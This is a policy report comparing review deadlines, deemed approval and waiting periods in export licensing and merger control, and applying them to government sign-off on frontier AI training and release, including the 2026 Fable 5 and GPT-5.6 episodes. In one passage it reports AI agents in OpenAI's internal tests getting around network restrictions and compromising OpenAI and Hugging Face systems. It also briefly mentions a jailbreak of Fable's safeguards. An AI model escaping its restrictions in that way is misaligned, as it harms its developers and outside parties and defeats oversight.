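# Review deadlines and deemed approval for government sign-off on AI training and deployment

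## What a review deadline is and which AI decisions it could cover

A review deadline is a legal limit on how long a public authority may take to decide on a request. Merger control, export licensing and drug trials all use such limits, and many of the relevant laws also specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. Review deadlines become relevant to AI when a developer needs government sign-off, meaning that the government must approve, or at least not refuse, before the developer may train or deploy a model. Proposals for sign-off mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

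Suppose a company asks its government for sign-off on a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The law allows 60 days for the review. The company has reserved the chips, but the 60 days pass without an answer. Whether the run may start depends on how the law treats a missed deadline, and lawmakers have broadly four rules to choose from.

### What silence means on day 60

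Under deemed approval the company may start, because the law treats an unanswered request as granted. The European Union's general law on service businesses, *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), works in this way, although it allows different arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest. (A government would presumably reach for that exception if the service were frontier AI.)

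A US rule on licences for private imaging satellites, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2020), is a gentler version with the same 60-day deadline. If the Secretary of Commerce hasn't responded by then, the applicant can request a licence but doesn't receive one automatically. The Secretary then has three days to grant it, unless there is specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules or both sides agree on more time. Missing the deadline shortens the time for a decision without making the test easier, because the Secretary has to presume compliance from the start (CustomsMobile, *License grant or denial*). In the training example, the company would write to the regulator on day 60, and the regulator would have to look at the application by day 63.

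Under deemed refusal, the company's application counts as refused on day 61 if the government has not decided. This can be better for the company than waiting, because an applicant can usually appeal a refusal but not the absence of a decision. ACA-Europe, an association of the European Union's highest administrative courts, notes that most legal systems use both deemed approval and deemed refusal, in various combinations.

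Automatic referral sends the undecided file to a higher authority. US export licensing does this in stages. *Part 750*, the licensing rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires every application to be decided or referred to the President within 90 days. BIS has nine days to deal with an application itself or send it to other departments, which then have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, a committee chair must rule within 14 days. A dissenting department can then appeal to two higher boards in turn and finally to the President. It has five days to file each of the three appeals, and each board has 11 days to decide. These steps add up to 90 days, but the procedure sets no time limit for the President. In the training example, referral would send the file to a minister or president on day 60, and the applicant would still be waiting for a decision.

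The last possibility is that missing the deadline has no consequence except a possible court order. The company must keep waiting, but it may sue. According to a law text on Open Casebook, US courts can compel an agency to do what it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but such suits are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline. The company in the example has such a deadline, but if it won, the court would ordinarily order the agency only to decide, not to approve. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites the Supreme Court for the point that an official who misses this type of deadline can still act afterward.

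Agencies have a poor record of meeting the deadlines Wu examines, but those deadlines are for writing regulations, so the record may not carry over neatly to permits. The US Environmental Protection Agency missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, and in a wider study of federal rules that Wu cites, agencies finished on average more than a year late. For the applicant, this arrangement is close to affirmative approval, under which the applicant must wait for an actual decision however long it takes.

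### The parts of a review clock

A review clock is the period a rule gives a reviewer to decide. The number of days is only one part of it, and export licensing has examples of nearly all the others.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the count | BIS registers the application in its electronic system |
| Complete file | What the applicant must hand in first | BIS returns a deficient application, and a resubmitted one counts as new |
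| Length | How many days the reviewer has | 90 calendar days for an export licence |
| Pause | When the count stops for a while | Days that the applicant spends answering a department's questions do not count |
| Extension | Whether the reviewer may add days | Once, for a limited time and with reasons, under the EU services directive |
| Expiry | What silence means at the end | An unresolved export case goes to the President |
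| Surviving powers | What the authority may still do after approval | BIS may revoke a licence without notice |

These parts determine when "day 60" falls. Suppose the company files on 1 March and the regulator accepts the file as complete on 20 March. The regulator later asks a technical question, which the company takes three weeks to answer. The sixtieth counted day is then 9 June, 100 days after filing, even though both sides have followed the rules.

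Drafters sometimes limit when the count of days toward a review deadline can be paused. When BIS wants to check a foreign buyer, the days are excluded from the count only if an official requests the check within five days of deciding that it is necessary, and if the resulting analysis reaches the licensing officials within five days. The check itself has no time limit. The executive order behind the 90-day limit, available on GovInfo, starts the count when the completed application is registered. The reviewer usually decides what counts as complete, and so can influence when the count starts.

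The powers an authority keeps after approval matter for a different reason. An authority that can later revoke an approval gives up less control by granting it, or by letting the deadline pass, as long as revoking it would still have an effect. Whether it would varies a great deal from one AI decision to another.

### Four AI decisions, and which of them can be undone

Starting a training run is the earliest decision that could need sign-off. The most demanding stage is pre-training, in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The decision is reversible in the sense that a developer can stop a run halfway or keep the finished model locked away, though it loses the money it has spent.

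AI systems can harm outsiders during training and testing, without being released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company.

It is also hard to define which training should need approval. Approval rules tend to single out large pre-training runs by the amount of computing they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts size as a proxy for danger at present but doubts that it will remain good enough. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, a later stage in which developers refine the model using less computing. Requiring sign-off only at the start of pre-training could leave post-training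 unreviewed.

Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use their strongest models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get, sometimes including permission to launch further training runs. The company can withdraw access at any time, but will find it harder to remove the code the model has written or undo its contribution to the design of its successor.

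It can be hard to decide when a review deadline should start for an internal system, because there may be no obvious day on which to file a request. Customers push a company towards distinct, stable versions of a product. Internal systems lack that pressure, and Kwon and Casper observe that engineers adjust and reconnect them continuously. The legal meaning of "deploy" is also unsettled. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word could usually be read as covering more than public release in the legal texts it examined. But Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, as applying only when a system goes to outside users.

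Release through a controlled service lets outsiders use the model while the developer keeps possession of it. Customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can block an account, tighten a filter or shut the service down, but customers keep whatever they have already obtained. They may even keep some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the developer never published the original model.

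Publishing or transferring the weights is the step that a developer can't reliably undo. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks from published weights spread irreversibly and across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A private transfer can perhaps be reversed if the recipient deletes every copy, but the sender largely has to trust the recipient to do so.

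Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain the step beforehand. A power to revoke approval, like the one BIS keeps over its licences, would therefore be very useful for a controlled service but almost useless once a model's weights are published.

### Who asks whom

The simplest setting is one government reviewing a private developer. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this review might develop in stages. Companies would at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance. A separate "release gate" would let regulators decide on deployment after independent tests. Belfield would allow a run only if regulators are assured that the risk is low, which points towards affirmative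 approval. The caseload would be small, since he says only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and they do so once or twice a year.

In the other setting, several governments jointly own a laboratory, and its management asks them for permission. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for such a project, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, there means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states governed Intelsat while a private company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years.

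Under the draft treaty, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights are major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent. (The summary of the proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text does not.) The draft sets no time limit on a vote. If the two-thirds is of all votes, and not just those cast, then not voting has the same effect as voting no, and no major decision can pass while the United States stays silent. Member countries would also need the organisation's approval for their own training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in a run, so a government could also be an applicant.

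For a private developer, who is outside the state, a review deadline partly protects its rights against the state. The managers of a joint laboratory work for the people who review them, so a deadline there mostly regulates what the owners may do to one another. A national project would fall somewhere between these two cases. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or disapprove the training of new models.

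### The slow reviewer, the obstructive reviewer and the unread file

Deadlines address two possible causes of delay, which a company waiting for a decision cannot tell apart. The reviewer may have a difficult file and too few people to read it. The reviewer may also be delaying on purpose to avoid giving the reasons that a refusal normally requires.

The remedies differ, however. Wu argues that penalties for lateness work best against an agency that shirks. An agency short of staff can meet a deadline only by taking people off other work, and some deadlines are unrealistic from the start. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 rules within a year, but agencies had written only 224 by May 2023.

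A rule can discourage deliberate silence by making whoever stays silent lose the chance to object. A department that wants to stop an export licence must give BIS its reasons and their legal basis within 30 days, or it counts as having no objection. Obstruction would be harder to define in a joint laboratory. Forethought lists bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among the risks of an international project, but also thinks the ability to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A member government that leaves a request unanswered might therefore sincerely believe it is using the project as intended.

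Deadlines raise the fear that a dangerous step will go ahead because time ran out before anyone understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish the time it takes to build alongside the time it takes to check. Their account of the OpenAI incident gives some idea of how long checking can take. Engineers there saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A 60-day clock that started with the first sighting could well have run out by then.

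## How the United States reviewed frontier models before release in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice kept frontier models from the public, and no published rule set how long it could do so. In June the Commerce Department's export controls led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The only published time limit meant for such reviews is in an executive order, an instruction from the President to federal agencies. The order gives the government up to 30 days to look at a model in advance, but doesn't require anyone to reach a decision.

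### Thirty days to look

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order lets the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger lay elsewhere, for example in biology, would seem to fall outside the review.

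The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides could choose those partners together.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a limited group of chosen organisations gets the model, which happens before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the 30 days as coming before deployment, and they are easy to misread as a wait before public release. The order sets no period between the limited release and the public one, and GPT-5.6 was later delayed between the two.

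This review clock is simpler than the one for an export licence. The developer picks the release date, and the 30 days are counted back from it. Thirty days is the maximum, so a week of access would also satisfy the order. The NSA has no deadline for saying whether a model is covered. The order attaches no consequence to the government's silence or disapproval at the end of the 30 days.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could therefore refuse access without breaking the order, but it couldn't use the order to sue an agency that kept testing past day 30. The licensing clause only stops officials from using the frontier-model section as authority for such requirements. Elsewhere, the order preserves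 agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The length of the window had been disputed for weeks. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that prominent technology executives had pushed back, though Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects of it". Since developers don't have to take part, the final 30-day limit matters mostly for planning. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, suggest that developers may need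 to allow for it in their release schedules.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic told the government the launch date several times and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims that the government explicitly approved the launch. Under a deemed approval rule, the difference between silence and approval would hardly matter. But no rule gave legal effect to silence or to an informal yes, and the company soon found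 that it could not rely on either.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to that call, though Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

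Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality and also employed foreign nationals. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

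Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for a reply by 26 June.

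On that day Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

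Published figures for the length of the suspension differ because they use different end dates. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days, from the directive to the end of the controls. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives 19, because the service returned to customers a day later. Organisations on the approved list had permission to use Mythos again after 14 days.

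By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. It is unclear whether this met a standard that Commerce had set in advance or the two sides worked out what would be enough as they went along. The licence requirement was lifted conditionally. The final letter, as quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, reserves the power to reimpose it if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

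### What the two sides said about the danger

The government's worries went beyond one jailbreak. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, to make sure the national security agencies had hardened their defences enough. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that a China-linked group was suspected of having already used Mythos.

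Trust between the administration and Anthropic had also weakened before Fable's release. The administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. They also write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked.

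Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests of the technique, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the single working exploit. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The statement adds that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statute to set out a transparent and technically grounded process for doing so.

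Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

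Anthropic has offered more evidence on the technical question, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI models, tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, which imposed the controls, but it doesn't address the concern about who already had access to Mythos.

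### An export rule used as a release rule

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its export control bureau, BIS, tell one company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence. The company gets no hearing first, and the letter needs no end date. The letter is therefore quick to use, but it is poorly suited to reviewing an AI release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal doubts. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals. Using a model over the internet also may not be an export, because the customer receives answers but never the weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract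 much of a model's capability by distillation. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even if the legal theory behind the controls had held, it would have applied only to foreign users. The letter didn't stop Americans from using Fable, and a developer that could verify nationality might have kept its domestic service running. The government got a complete withdrawal largely because Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationality.

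If Anthropic had applied for a licence on 12 June, the usual 90-day limit would presumably have run out on 10 September at the earliest, and an undecided application would then have gone to the President. Commerce instead ended the case by dropping the licence requirement, and the letter had set no timetable for doing so. The House members seem to have noticed this, since they asked separately about the timelines for getting a licence and for restoring access.

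### GPT-5.6 and the request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 26 June, the same day Mythos partly returned. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. It had intended an open launch but began with a limited preview at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview went to around 20 organisations, all approved by the government.

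TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on a report by The Information, says the administration would approve customers case by case. The request for a staggered release followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments or criminals could use the models.

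OpenAI said it planned general availability "in the coming weeks", but nobody published an end date. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and the available accounts cite no law as the basis for the request. But Fable was still offline when OpenAI agreed, and the company had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it, and the company objected to government previews becoming a standing requirement, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 rollout to trusted partners following US government request*.

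### Why a window is not a deadline

Neither case followed the framework the executive order called for, because agencies had not finished it. The table compares the order's 30-day window with what the government did.

| | Window in the order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the clock | The developer gives access before a release it has planned | Commerce's letter, after reports of a jailbreak | A government request before launch |
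| What could extend it | Only the developer's agreement to wait | Commerce's discretion, as the letter had no end date | Further requests, as long as OpenAI agreed |
| What happens at expiry | The developer may proceed, but holds no approval | No expiry; Commerce had to lift the controls | No expiry; OpenAI waited for a green light |
| Legal power | None over the developer | Export control law, on a contested reading | None cited |

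Suppose a developer opens a model to government testers on 1 September and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 October. If the developer has heard nothing by then, it can go ahead under the order, but it has gained no legal protection by waiting. Under deemed approval, the model would now be approved, whereas under affirmative approval the developer would still be waiting.

The window is most like a waiting period, in which the applicant may not proceed until a fixed time has passed and may then proceed unless the reviewer acts. However, the order does not require the developer to wait, and it does not give the reviewer a way to stop the release before time runs out, as the law behind a real waiting period normally does. An NSA tester who found something alarming on day 29 would have to persuade the developer to delay the release or find an agency with some other power to use. Commerce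 roughly followed the second route in June, when it acted three days after the launch. Some proposals would turn the window into a real deadline by letting the release proceed when the window expires.

A deadline on its own would not have prevented the June dispute. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the objection came from outside the government after the model was public. However long the review before release, someone would still have needed to decide what new information justifies withdrawing permission and how soon the developer gets a second decision. The late intervention was technically possible because Anthropic controlled access to Fable and could switch it off in an evening.

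Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that commercial pressure will tend to rush any check required before release. She would prefer to tie reviews less closely to release dates and assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the order's window may miss because it depends on a planned release to outsiders.

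### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The unknowns Conner listed include which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The framework may keep the 30-day window unchanged, or the agencies may have added rules for extensions and for what happens when the window ends. Outsiders can't check this or whether the government is meeting its own time limits.

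The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the steps since April amount to licensing. It allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a secret process would let a president favour friendly companies. The licensing description seems broadly right for June and July, when both companies in practice waited for affirmative approval, with no deadline for a decision. But two cases are little evidence of a settled system, and an official told Axios after the Fable order that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos.

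The next public step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. It did not change review times. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress treats as early attempts at a legal framework. The Center wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to challenge in court.

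## Merger review: when the clock starts, pauses and restarts

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait 30 days. Unlike the 30-day window in the executive order on frontier models, this wait is compulsory, and companies that complete the deal early face daily fines. Merger review is a useful test of review deadlines because the applicant is usually in a hurry and the reviewer depends on the applicant for much of its information. In the most serious cases, reviews have recently taken ten to twelve months.

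### Two periods of 30 days

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976 because companies often completed mergers before anyone in government had examined them. Even when the government later proved that a merger was illegal, courts often would not unwind it, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. (The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, shares merger review with the Justice Department.)

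In most deals, both companies notify both agencies, which agree on one to investigate if the deal needs a closer look. Under the Act, now part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, the waiting period begins when the agencies have received both completed notifications. A company that can't supply everything may still start the clock by explaining what is missing and why, which makes it harder for a reviewer to stall a deal by asking for something that doesn't exist. eCFR's *Transmittal Rules* require an agency to notify a company promptly if its filing is deficient. The start date then moves to the day a proper filing arrives.

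The agencies can end the waiting period early, let it run out or ask for more information. How often they end it early depends heavily on policy. They granted 265 of 911 requests for early termination in fiscal year 2025 but none of 780 in fiscal year 2023.

A "second request" is the agency's formal demand for further information and documents. The agency must send it before the first 30 days are over, and the companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after they have answered. (The periods are shorter for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders.) In an example from the rules, the agency sends requests to both companies on day 26. One answers on day 35 and the other on day 44, so the waiting period ends on day 74, 30 days after the later answer.

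The agency can't issue another second request to gain more time, since only a federal court can extend the second period. Informal requests to clarify an answer do not stop the clock. The weak point is the gap between the two periods, which has no fixed length. Companies must answer the second request "within a reasonable time", and their notification lapses if they still haven't answered 18 months after filing.

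The second 30 days begin once the companies have "substantially complied", and the two sides may disagree about whether they have. A company can take the dispute to a senior official who is not directly responsible for the case, and the agency can ask a court to extend the wait until the company complies. In 2004 the FTC authorised its staff to seek such an order against the coal company Arch Coal. According to *After Responding to the Second Request*, Arch Coal withdrew its claim to have complied and supplied more information before the agency could file the case.

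### What the companies have when time runs out

When the waiting period ends, the companies have a year to complete the merger, but it has not been approved. Under the Act, an agency's inaction does not prevent a legal challenge to the merger "at any time" later. A waiting period therefore differs from deemed approval, in which an agency's inaction counts as approval.

After one authority clears a merger, others may still challenge it. In 2026 the Justice Department closed its eight-month investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and published a statement explaining why it thought the deal would help competition. A group of state attorneys general then sued to block the deal, according to *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), part of the law firm Dechert's regular survey of merger investigations. Several states also sued over the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna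 after the department had cleared it. A preliminary injunction stopped the companies from combining their operations before trial, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026).

Letting the clock run out is less risky for an agency that can still sue later. But Congress created the waiting period because suing later had worked badly.

### Agreements to wait longer

The agencies can get more than the second 30 days without going to court through a timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to close for a set time, even if the waiting period has ended. The FTC points out that its model agreement does not change the date the waiting period legally expires.

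Under the FTC's model agreement, as described by National Law Review, the companies wait 60 days after complying in simpler cases, 90 in more complex ones and possibly longer in very complicated industries. They must give 30 days' notice before declaring that they have complied, and can't give that notice until at least ten days after signing the agreement. The final waiting period therefore starts at least 40 days after signing.

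The Justice Department's 2018 model set a standard wait of 60 days. The department raised it to 90 days in September 2020 in response to COVID-19, according to its page *Merger Enforcement*. Fortes and May (2026) report in *US DOJ offers phased second-request review in exchange for timing agreement* that the wait returned to 60 days in July 2026, still twice the statutory period.

Companies sign timing agreements to avoid the consequences of refusing. According to Jones Day's *US Antitrust Agencies Introduce Reforms* (2019), an agency may be less willing to narrow its second request, limit the number of witnesses it questions or commit to finishing by a certain date if the companies refuse. An agency short of time can also go to court to block the deal. The statutory deadline gives companies bargaining power, but they often trade it away.

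A buyer can also restart the first 30 days by withdrawing its notification and refiling. It can do this once without paying a new fee if it refiles within two business days, the deal has not materially changed and the agency has not yet issued a second request. This gives the agency about another month, which a buyer may prefer to a second request. Applicants use similar tactics in US foreign investment reviews and in permit cases under the Clean Water Act.

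### How 30 days becomes a year

Suppose two companies sign a merger agreement on 5 January 2026 and file four weeks later. The buyer refiles once, the companies need about six months to answer the second request, and they have agreed to wait 90 days after that. Each step follows the rules.

| Date | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Both companies file | 0 |
| 4 March | The buyer withdraws on the last day of the waiting period | 30 |
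| 6 March | The buyer refiles, and a new 30 days begin | 32 |
| 3 April | The agency issues a second request | 60 |
| 30 September | Both companies have substantially complied | 240 |
| 30 October | The statutory waiting period ends | 270 |
| 29 December | The timing agreement allows the companies to close | 330 |

The companies can close 358 days after signing. The agency has not missed a deadline, and no court has extended one. The companies took 180 days to answer the second request, more than half the time since filing. The timing agreement added 60 days beyond the statutory period, and refiling added about a month. If the companies had agreed to wait only 60 days after complying, they could have closed at the end of November.

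### How many deals this affects

Very few deals go through anything like this. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies issued second requests in 41 of the 1,944 transactions where they could have, or 2.1 per cent. The share has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 per cent over the past ten years. It is much higher for the largest deals, with 4 of the 19 worth over $10 billion receiving one. For most companies, therefore, the 30-day clock works roughly as written.

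Serious cases take much longer. Dechert found that significant US investigations ending in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.9 months on average (median 10.8), down from a record average of 12.3 months in 2025. Akin (2026), another law firm, found the same average for the first half of 2026 among cases whose outcome the agencies announced.

These averages come from small and unusual groups of cases. Dechert counted nine investigations in the first half of 2026, and Akin notes that the agencies publicise relatively few outcomes of second requests. Investigations that end without publicity could well have a different average. Still, Dechert advises companies facing a significant investigation to allow about ten months, and another 6 to 12 months if they want to be able to fight an unfavourable decision in court.

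*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), published by the app developers' trade group ACT | The App Association, argues that such delays can prevent AI innovation outright because companies need quick access to data, talent and computing power. The group has an interest in faster approvals, and most deals never receive a second request. Its argument is stronger for the few large deals that do, particularly if the companies can't predict how long the review will last.

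### Europe's deemed approval

The European Union gives its reviewer a stronger reason to answer on time than the United States does. Companies must notify the European Commission of mergers above certain thresholds and normally may not complete them until the Commission clears them. If the Commission misses its deadline, Article 10(6) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) treats the merger as compatible with the common market. This is deemed approval, unlike the expiry of the American waiting period.

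The first stage, Phase I, lasts 25 working days. It extends to 35 if the companies offer commitments, such as selling a factory, or if a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts 90 working days. Commitments offered late in that stage add 15 days, and the companies can request or agree to up to 20 more. The two stages together take at most 160 working days, or about seven and a half months, unless the Commission pauses the clock.

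The European Commission can pause the clock only when a company is responsible for missing information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision. An ordinary question is not enough. The American rule is looser, because any "second request" for information keeps the waiting period open until the companies answer.

The European Commission's clock for reviewing a merger starts on the working day after the Commission receives complete information, under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004). Companies therefore usually discuss draft notifications with officials before they file, and these talks have no statutory deadline.

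Two cases from 2026 show how much time can pass before filing. The investment firm Carlyle's purchase of BASF Coatings and the building materials company Holcim's purchase of Xella each took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, although both reviews finished within the standard 35 working days, or about seven weeks. The companies had signed in October 2025 but didn't notify the Commission until April 2026. They may have spent some of that time on their own preparations, so the Commission may not be responsible for all of it.

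These cases were fast by recent standards. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) found that the seven Phase II cases then pending had taken more than ten months on average just to get from announcement to filing. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* reported that Phase II cases completed in the first nine months of 2023 averaged 17.5 months, more than twice the maximum length of the two formal stages. Dechert also saw companies withdrawing and refiling again in Phase I, and questioned whether that stage was long enough for deals that needed commitments.

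Deemed approval probably contributes to the long talks. The Commission loses its chance to object once the deadline passes, so it has good reason to get its questions answered before the clock starts. Companies often go along because they gain nothing from a filing that the Commission rejects as incomplete.

### China and the deals that ran out of time

China's Anti-Monopoly Law also sets firm deadlines for merger review, at least on paper. It allows 30 days for an initial review, up to 90 for a further review and up to 60 for an extension, or 180 days in total. If the regulator misses a deadline, the companies may go ahead with the merger. Before 2022, companies in difficult cases often withdrew and refiled as the 180 days ran out.

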